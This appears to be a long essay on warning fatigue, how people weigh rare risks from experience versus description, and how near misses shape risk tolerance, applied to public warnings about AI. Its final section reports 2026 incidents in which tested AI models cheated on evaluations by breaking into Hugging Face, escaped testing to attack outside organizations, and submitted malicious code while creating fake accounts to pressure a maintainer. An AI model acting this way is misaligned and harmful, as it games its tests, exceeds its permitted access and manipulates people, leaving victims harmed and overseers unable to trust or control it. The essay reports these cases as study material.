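Tornado warnings provide the best test of whether false alarms reduce trust, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

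Surveys of how people respond are less consistent. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although they did not perceive more false alarms than people elsewhere. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. They found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to take shelter.

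Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, the outcome that matters most, but they could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect survival. The surveys asked about behavior directly, but people may overstate how careful they are. False alarms may therefore lead to some deaths, but the evidence does not support the common assumption that a few of them make people ignore the next warning.

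People also have good reason to respond to an imperfect alarm. If a tornado follows one warning in four, the risk during a warning is still far higher than on an ordinary afternoon, and an hour in the basement is a minor inconvenience. The same reasoning supports heeding imperfect warnings about any rare disaster, as long as the precaution isn't too burdensome.

### What restores attention

Changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation. In Vance and colleagues' field experiment, people whose warnings varied in design remained much more likely to heed them after three weeks than people who kept seeing the same one.

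Requiring people to interact with the important information can also limit habituation. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up window many times, then changed its text. Heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds when the window was ordinary, but caused no such decline when the window forced them to interact with the text itself. A hospital would have to remove needless alarms before trying this, because requiring nurses to do it for 187 alarms a day would make the overload worse.

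The usual way to restore trust after a false alarm is to explain it. John Sorensen's *Hazard Warning Systems* (2000), a review of 20 years of research, concluded that false alarms need not weaken people's response if people understand why they happened. In a laboratory task in which people decided whether to treat roads against ice, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) found that false alarms modestly reduced trust and compliance, and that people made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

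AI chatbots often attach similar disclaimers to answers regardless of the topic, the risk or the system's confidence, and *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users may come to treat them as background text. A disclaimer that an answer could be wrong may also make users trust the answer more, because they see it as a sign of honesty. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that warns people about risks while they use ChatGPT or Claude, recommends concentrating on serious concerns and limiting repeated warnings. No one has yet tested whether this would keep people's attention once the tool was no longer new.

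### Public warnings about AI, 2019 to 2026

Public warnings about AI have grown more severe since 2019. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Skeptics still cite this as a false alarm, though the precaution delayed the full release by only nine months.

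In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but AI companies did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Kestin and Soares, its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for any specific action.

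The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, but more for its remedies than its warnings. In July more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked for a mechanism to control the pace of development.

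On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), though only the last four months were at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and said the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

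Four days later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, explains that Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, rather than stopping. Amodei promised these evaluators desks and badges at Anthropic, and asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly committed to embedded evaluators too.

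### Whether the public has grown tired of these warnings

Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, and members of both parties in Congress called for regulation. That is more attention than would be expected if each warning had dulled the response to the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, note that Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years, but think that the tone and timing of this one "struck a nerve".

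The circumstances were also new. Coxon had given up a job to speak out, the midterm elections were near, and AI agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. A changed warning can restore attention even when people have grown used to the old one, so people may still have tired of more routine statements despite this response. View counts also measure attention, not belief, and can include the same person several times.

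Some commentators describe weariness. Robbins (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. Others distrust the people giving the warnings. Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings help sell the technology by advertising its power. These are opinion pieces and don't measure how the public responds.

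Distrust is reasonable when a prediction has failed, but a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a warning about extinction, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance were exactly 10%, spread evenly over the decade, humanity would still have about a 97% chance of surviving the first three years. Amodei's claim that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months is easier to check, and would be a better reason for distrust if it proved wrong.

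Polling evidence conflicts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60% in various polls. They found no sustained public mobilization after the letter and statement of 2023, and Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. But *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite surveys by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, so the difference may come from the wording of the questions. Even a fall that large would not show that the warnings caused it. And if the public had hardly responded in the first place, as the searches suggest, repeated warnings could not have dulled the response much.

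The Harvard event described earlier provides the closest thing to a measurement of whether repeated exposure dulls the response. Estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the risk beforehand, 10 points among those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the smaller rises among people more familiar with the risk were not due to their starting near the top of the scale.

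The pattern is consistent with fatigue, but also with sound learning, since a person who has already weighed an argument has no reason to change their mind when someone repeats it. It would count as fatigue only if people also responded less to new evidence, and the event did not test that.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, while others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no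 longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People rated those harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they read. So a warning about one AI risk need not reduce people's concern about the others, at least after a single reading.

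Raising someone's estimate of a risk may not persuade them to do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate extinction to their own lives. But this method only ranks messages against one another, so messages about extinction might still persuade people on their own.

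The forum essay describes a randomized trial in which the research group Social Change Lab measured the willingness of 3,467 British adults to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Extinction was the least motivating theme in both the British and American results, though the results for jobs differed.

Campaigners may still be able to mention extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then discussing the summer's hacking incident, and only then describing future catastrophes. This advice comes from focus groups, without a randomized comparison.

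None of these experiments varied how many warnings people received, so they can't show whether a tenth warning works less well than a first. By 2025 many participants had been hearing about extinction for more than two years, so its low scores may mean that the theme was always weak or that repetition weakened it. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by asking participants how much they had already heard, as Kestin and Soares did, and checking whether extinction also ranks last among people who are new to the idea.

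## Why rare disasters are underweighted when people learn from experience

A warning describes a possible disaster, but people who use a technology see a sample of outcomes that rarely includes one. People who know a risk only from such experience tend to give rare events less weight in their choices than people who have read the odds do. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

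### The same gambles, described and sampled

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students in Haifa, Israel, choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the amounts and odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing one button for a final draw that paid real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so 25 people in each group chose between any given pair.

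| Option A | Option B | Rare outcome | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance to win 4 | 25% chance to win 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance to lose 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance to lose 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
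| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance to win 32 | 25% chance to win 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

In every pair, the students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome had less weight. The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference for the 20% chance to win 4 could easily have been luck. The 10% chance to lose 32 most resembles a technological hazard, because people could either accept a small, certain loss of 3 points or take a gamble that usually lost nothing. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points, but twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading the odds.

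Later studies found a smaller gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it was only about 7.5 points, perhaps because people neglected rare outcomes on both sides and the two errors partly canceled. A company deciding whether to pay for a precaution faces a choice more like the one with a certain option, where the gap is larger.

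### How small samples hide rare events

Much of the gap comes from the same arithmetic as for safe records. If an event has probability p on each of n independent tries, the chance of never seeing it is

(1 − p)^n

About 61% of people who try something 50 times never see an event that has a 1% chance of happening on each try, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61. It takes 69 tries to have an even chance of seeing it.

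The other 39% see the event at least once in 50 tries, so the rate in their own records is 2% or more. The average over everyone is still 1%. Personal experience therefore makes most people too relaxed and a minority too worried. If they voted on a precaution, each going by their own record, the relaxed majority could reject it even though the group's average estimate was correct. Pooling their records would help, since 50 such people would have 2,500 tries and expect to find about 25 events.

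The students in Haifa took much smaller samples, with a median of 15 clicks across both buttons. On average, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. All 12 students who had seen the loss of 32 less often than expected took that gamble, compared with six of the 13 others. In the studies that Wulff and colleagues combined, people who decided for themselves when to stop sampling missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. In those trials, they mostly chose sensibly given what they had seen, taking the option with the better average in their own sample about 89% of the time.

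Many real hazards are far rarer than the ones in these gambles. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which causes a fever-related seizure in at least 2 of every 10,000 children. At that rate, a doctor would have to give 3,466 shots to have an even chance of seeing at least one such seizure. A parent who has just read about seizures and a doctor who has never seen one may therefore disagree about the vaccine even if both know the statistics.

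### What remains when the sample is accurate

In 2006 Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested that unrepresentative samples explained the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that something else also contributes. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues supports them. In trials where people had seen outcomes at close to their true rates, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Those problems supplied only 690 trials, but the gap also remained when all 3,681 matching trials were analyzed.

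One possible explanation for the remaining difference is recency, the tendency to rely on the latest outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues predicted each student's choice correctly 75% of the time from the later half of that student's clicks, and 59% of the time from the earlier half. Relying on recent outcomes shrinks an already small sample. If one disaster falls at random among 100 tries, there is a 90% chance that it is not among the last ten.

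In the combined data, late outcomes predicted choices better than early ones only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. When experimenters fixed the number of draws, early and late outcomes predicted choices about equally well. Fading memory is a poor explanation for this difference, because the fixed samples were longer on average and people should have forgotten more of them. Perhaps people who control their own sampling stop once a few draws lead them to a choice, which would make the last draws better predictors of it. Wulff and colleagues note that stopping in this way cannot by itself make people underweight rare events.

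People may also give a rare outcome less weight than its frequency in their sample warrants, but the evidence conflicts. In Wulff and colleagues' review, 12 analyses found too little weight and 14 found too much. Rarity is also not the only source of the gap between sampled and described choices. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found a gap even when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes.

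Some of the underweighting may happen while people learn from outcomes, before they face a choice. Erdman, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based risk taking is primarily shaped by prior learning*, followed 100 people through 28 days of choices based on earlier outcomes. Changes in people's risk-taking came mainly from changes in how strongly they learned from gains and losses, not in how they weighed them when choosing. If technology users behave similarly, someone who learns little from small failures could decide carefully and still rely on too favorable an impression of the technology.

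### Taking more risk before seeing any results

People may also take more risks for reasons unrelated to learning. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people, who repeatedly chose between a gamble and a safer option. They could always see the odds, but they gambled more when they saw the result after each choice. If the researchers told them in advance that they would see results, they gambled more from the first choice, before there was anything to learn from. Their choices did not improve, because they gambled more whether or not the gamble was the better option on average.

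When people saw only the result of the option they chose, they probably gambled out of curiosity, since they couldn't otherwise learn how the gamble would turn out. When they saw both results, their choices suggested that they wanted to avoid the regret of turning down a gamble that then paid off. In that case, the effect was largest for gambles that paid off 90% of the time.

Most of these gambles offered gains, and none involved a rare catastrophe. But a technology with a small chance of disaster also pays off nearly every time. A company that watches its rivals profit from such a technology might adopt it to avoid regret, without having learned that it is safe.

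### After a disaster, and after reading about one

Experience can also make people too cautious. In the hot-stove effect, one very bad outcome stops a person or animal from trying something again, so they never gather the experience that might change their mind. A cat burned by a hot stove, for example, may avoid cold stoves as well. Suppose a tool fails once in every 100 uses and happens to fail on the first. Someone who then gives it up has only seen it fail and never learns that it usually works, while someone whose first use goes well keeps using it and eventually learns how often it fails. Mistaken bad impressions can therefore last longer than mistaken good ones.

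The effect weakens if people cannot avoid the activity or can see what would have happened if they had tried again. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked hard and turned sharply less often after a severe crash. Their caution lasted at least two months, but risky driving partly rebounded in the third. Investors can stay out of the market for longer, and people who have lived through an economic disaster such as the Great Depression take fewer financial risks afterwards. That caution is excessive only if it goes beyond what they learned from the disaster.

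Communities also show what looks like generational amnesia. A study of 1,300 settlements found that respect for floods faded in the second generation after a major flood, when people moved back toward the river.

People who have only read about a rare risk can give it too much weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this tendency into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose when they are told the odds. Parents who read only about a vaccine's side effects, for example, may overweight a tiny risk. Hertwig and Wulff suggest also telling them about the rare harms of the disease, so that they don't overweight only the vaccine's risks. However, researchers usually define "too much weight" relative to the average outcome, and a person can reasonably turn down a gamble with a good average if one loss would ruin them.

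### Adding a warning to safe experience

Most people who use a technology have both warnings about its risks and their own experience of using it. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested whether it matters which comes first. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing them $15. Some participants read a warning about this loss before they started. Others read it after 50 choices and learned that the risk had been there from the start.

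By the second half, both groups had the same information, so anyone who simply combined the evidence would choose the same way in either group. In the second experiment, where every participant saw what both buttons paid after each choice, people warned early chose the risky button 53% of the time in the second half, compared with 80% for people warned late. In the third experiment, where participants would not learn of any loss until the end, the figures were 46% and 71%. People warned late accepted more risk without evidence to justify the difference, which is close to a laboratory version of drift in tolerated risk.

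Neither group was clearly making a mistake, since the risky button paid slightly more on average. To find out what people prefer without first experiencing safe outcomes, Barron and colleagues described both buttons in full to 50 new participants, who decided in advance how to use all 100 turns. Among those who had to pick one button for every turn, 28% picked the risky one. Those who could divide their turns between the buttons gave the risky one 24% on average. So even people who were warned early took about twice as much risk as people who had only read a description, although deciding in advance may also have made the latter more cautious.

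An early warning helped only if people were already making choices. In another version of the experiment, participants watched the first 50 pairs of outcomes before they began to choose. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference, and even those warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time.

Part of the timing effect faded quickly. The researchers estimate that right after the late warning, people who received it were about 35 percentage points more likely to choose the risky button, partly out of habit. Fifty choices later, habit had almost no influence, but a difference of about 20 points remained because these people still gave the warning less weight. The session lasted at most half an hour, so it cannot show what happens over months.

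Other evidence suggests that a description of the odds can quickly lose its influence. In an analysis by Ido Erev and colleagues (2017), cited by Hertwig and Wulff, a few choices with feedback eliminated or reversed most of the well-known biases in choices from stated odds, even though people could still read the odds. When Nasioulas and colleagues re-analyzed part of the same data, they found only a small rise in gambling, from 38% to 42% of choices, and no sign that people were learning from results. But they left out gambles with a 1% or 99% chance, so their analysis does not show how feedback affects choices involving rare disasters.

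Patients responded to a drug warning in a similar way outside the laboratory. In 1995 American regulators put their strongest warning on cisapride, a stomach drug linked to several deaths. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. Existing patients may have discounted the warning because they had taken the drug without harm. But they also had good reason to worry less, since they knew they had tolerated the drug and might also have known that it helped them.

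Simulated experience could make a description more vivid. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which students sampled possible returns from a risky investment fund before deciding how much to invest. These students estimated the chance of a loss more accurately than students who had only read a description, and they invested more. Better understanding can therefore increase risk-taking. Designers simulating a very rare disaster also have to choose between showing it at its true rate, so that most people never see it, and showing it to everyone, which may make it seem common.

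### Catastrophes that nobody can sample

Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, and many have stayed despite warnings and offers of money to leave. Someone who has lived there for 20 years has seen about 7,300 days without an eruption. With the uniform prior described earlier, the chance that tomorrow will be quiet is above 99.9%, but the chance of another 20 quiet years is about 50%.

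People who use AI every day have likewise seen its common mistakes many times but know its worst risks only from description. The experiments suggest that people may give an AI catastrophe too much weight if they have only read about it, and too little if they hear the warning after hundreds of harmless uses. Many people began using ChatGPT before they heard the extinction warnings of 2023, like the participants whom Barron and colleagues warned late. But the pessimism of young American adults suggests that safe use does not reassure everyone.

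The experiments are also a simplified model of AI risk. Olschewski (2023) points out in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of them involve repeated choices between two options with numerical results. A participant's own click causes the loss, whereas an AI catastrophe might begin in a laboratory that most users have nothing to do with. In that case, users' harmless conversations are hardly a sample of the risk.

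If warnings work best when people are making their first choices, a developer should explain the danger when a user first gives an AI agent access to a bank account, rather than after months of safe use. A regulator could also set safety conditions before approving the first product of a new kind.

Waiting for more experience would not work for the worst disasters. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, so anyone looking back at the record will find no such event, whether the risk was 1 in 50 a year or 1 in a million. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival. Even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, a short safe record proves little, as with the shuttle. Estimates of such a risk have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do and smaller failures that people survive and can study.

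## Whether narrow escapes reassure or warn

Smaller failures can teach people about a disaster they have never experienced, but people can draw opposite lessons from the same event. Suppose a hurricane heads for a town and turns away in the last hour. One resident concludes that the town is safer than everyone feared, while another concludes that it nearly flooded. The storm was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Robin Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first interpretation resilient (the disaster did not happen) and the second vulnerable (it almost happened). If people usually adopt the resilient interpretation, each near miss could slightly increase the risk they tolerate.

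### Rating a manager and driving a rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck saved the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly lower after a failure. Only luck separates a near miss from a failure, so a rating based on the quality of the decisions should be the same for both.

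In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a dust storm was likely. The students played for payoffs. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took the riskier option more often and felt less at risk.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the statistical probability of failure. Their analysis suggests that the near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimates of that probability. They speculate that people feel safer because they associate the hazard with good outcomes, but estimate probabilities by following rules. If people make riskier choices while their estimates stay the same, the drift is purely in the risk they tolerate. However, the analysis does not rule out that some participants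 revised their estimates too.

Pilots judge near misses in much the same way. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey in which 142 pilots read stories about pilots who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments alone. Some of the pilots in the stories landed without incident, some lost sight of the ground but turned back, and some crashed. Participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk, although all had taken off into the same conditions. They judged those who turned back much like those who had no trouble. Most participants flew small aircraft and had little experience, so airline captains might answer differently.

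### Describing the same escape in two ways

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who read about earlier hurricane near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. The effect also appeared among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, about whether to evacuate, near misses still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

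The next experiments, reported in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), reversed this effect. They compared near misses that people saw as disasters that did not occur with near misses that they saw as disasters that almost happened. The first kind led to riskier choices and the second to more precautions. A description can do this by making the damage easy to picture. For example, a storm that leaves your house untouched might also drop a tree where your car usually stands. You lose nothing with or without the fallen tree, but the tree makes it easier to picture what could have happened. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of real expertise.

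In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) measured what leads people to see a near miss as reassurance or as a warning. In a later hurricane experiment in the same line of research, people who read about a near miss without damage became more optimistic in general and took less protective action, but their appetite for risk stayed the same. This supports the idea that the feeling of danger changes first. According to Dillon, near misses act through memory to change how bad people imagine the consequences would be, not how likely they think the event is.

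All of these decisions concern invented situations, and the researchers call the reassured response "illegitimate" on the assumption that participants should have trusted the stated odds. But a participant might reasonably doubt that odds for a whole coastline apply to a house that has stayed dry through several storms.

### Real storms and real money

Hurricane Dorian provided a test outside the laboratory. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as the storm approached in 2019, and 255 of them again several months after it had missed the state. Their average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, while their estimates of the yearly chance of a flood did not change significantly. That matches Dillon and Tinsley's mechanism. But people answered the first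 survey with a major hurricane offshore, so their worry may have just returned to its usual level. Without a survey from before the storm, the study cannot show whether they ended up less worried than they had been originally.

Other field evidence is divided. In the 1970s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found signs that people who had escaped flood damage let their insurance lapse. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about leaving when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer. Daniel Hallstrom and Kerry Smith studied house prices in Lee County, Florida, which Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed in 1992. Homes in the county's flood zones then lost about 19% of their value relative to homes outside them, apparently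 because buyers took the storm as a warning of what could happen there.

An experiment with real money also did not find the reassuring effect. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people trade insurance against a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player 18 units. In a near-loss, the wheel stopped next to the losing field. In two versions, a random price gave people a reason to state honestly what the insurance was worth to them, and near-losses did not significantly change their answers. In the third, people traded with one another, and buyers became more cautious after a near-loss, offering about 0.26 units more, compared with an average bid of 2.2.

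Heinrich and colleagues think these traders were reacting to how they expected others to react, although seeing other people's bids may also have influenced them. The experiment is not a direct replication of the 2008 studies, and each person experienced only about two near-losses. In a similar 2017 experiment, people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just short of the loss and less cautious when it stopped just past it.

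The wheel is a clear case in which a near miss should not change anyone's mind about the risk. Everyone could see that the chance of a loss was 1 in 18, and a stop beside the losing field does not change that chance on the next spin.

### When an escape is evidence of safety

With most technologies, nobody knows the odds, so a near miss does carry information. Suppose a disaster requires two things to go wrong. First something dangerous happens, with probability c on each run, and then whatever normally prevents harm fails, with probability q. The risk per run is c × q. Start with a uniform prior for each, as with the safe records earlier. After n runs with k close calls and no disaster, the estimates are

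c ≈ (k + 1)/(n + 2) and q ≈ 1/(k + 2)

| Close calls in 100 runs | Estimated chance of a close call (c) | Estimated chance that one ends in disaster (q) | Estimated risk per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.49% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 33% | 0.65% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 8.3% | 0.90% |

The two residents in the hurricane town are therefore each partly right, because every close call that ends well is a reason to think that close calls are less deadly but more common. Under these assumptions the second effect is larger, so a record with ten close calls should worry people more than a clean record of the same length.

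The answer changes if people already know how often the danger arises. If c is known to be 10%, a single close call lowers the estimated risk from 5% to 3.3%, because it gives new information only about the protection. A coastal town with a century of storm records knows roughly how often severe surges occur, so residents have good reason to feel safer when the sea wall holds against one.

They would have no such reason if the storm had merely changed course. An escape is evidence of robustness only if its cause will still be present next time. Engineers can often check this by measuring how much margin remained. Holding with a meter to spare is evidence that a wall is robust, but not if it held only because the tide happened to be low. The next event must also resemble the last one, which was not the case for the space shuttle *Columbia*.

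### The foam strikes on Columbia

*Columbia* broke apart over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its seven crew members. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damage during the return to Earth.

Foam from the fuel tank had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, although NASA's design requirements did not permit debris that could damage them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Technicians repaired the dents after each landing, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from where the tank joined the shuttle dented one of the booster rockets. Managers assigned people to study the cause but did not halt flights,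 and *Columbia* launched two flights later. While it was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

The long record was evidence that ordinary foam strikes rarely destroyed a shuttle. But the piece that hit *Columbia* came from the same area as the one in October, and investigators knew of only six earlier foam losses from that area. With the uniform prior, six losses without a disaster give a 1 in 8 chance that the next one ends in disaster. That prior is crude, and an engineer might have defended a lower figure, but the hundreds of small dents would not have justified it.

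Peter Madsen, who studies how organizations learn from failure, examined how NASA handled near misses. According to Design World, people there were better at recording and using them when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, and *Columbia* flew at a time when they reported few. Tinsley likewise says that poor leadership is sometimes to blame when organizations learn nothing from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. Replacing a manager would not remove those factors, because the next manager would react to a safe landing in the same way.

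### What aviation does with near misses

The United States created its aviation reporting system after a fatal crash that repeated another airline's near miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

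The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA runs it because people were reluctant to confess to the regulator. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA removes names and passes on the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

Near-miss reports can reveal that a problem exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Pilots choose what to report, and the number of reported near collisions in the air varies too much between databases to work out the true total. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes "blind spots" of this kind, which leave many types of near miss unreported.

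Reporting also does little good if nobody acts on the reports. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines improved after accidents, their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. This is probably the best evidence that the laboratory effect matters in practice, because it comes from professionals, over many years, in an industry that works hard at safety.

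One remedy is to replace people's interpretation of a near miss with a calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor program estimates, for each significant event at a reactor, how likely the core was to be damaged given what had already gone wrong, so an event that harmed nobody can still be rated as serious. A simpler remedy is to remind people what is at stake. In three studies, short messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or caution about risk led MBA students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically.

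### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies had a run of such events in the summer of 2026. In one, the Hugging Face break-in described earlier, the models OpenAI was testing were trying to cheat on their evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations.

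A third case occurred in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted.

These incidents were near misses only in comparison with something much worse, such as lasting damage to essential services. Hugging Face and the three organizations that Anthropic's model attacked suffered actual intrusions. It is also unclear how much luck helped prevent a worse outcome. Models that break into a company to cheat on a test have a narrow aim, which limits the damage, but nobody has shown that the next model to get out will have one too.

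The responses are not simply resilient or vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan came closest to a resilient interpretation, finding some reassurance in the incidents even as they revised their views. In the calculation above, they raised c and kept q low.

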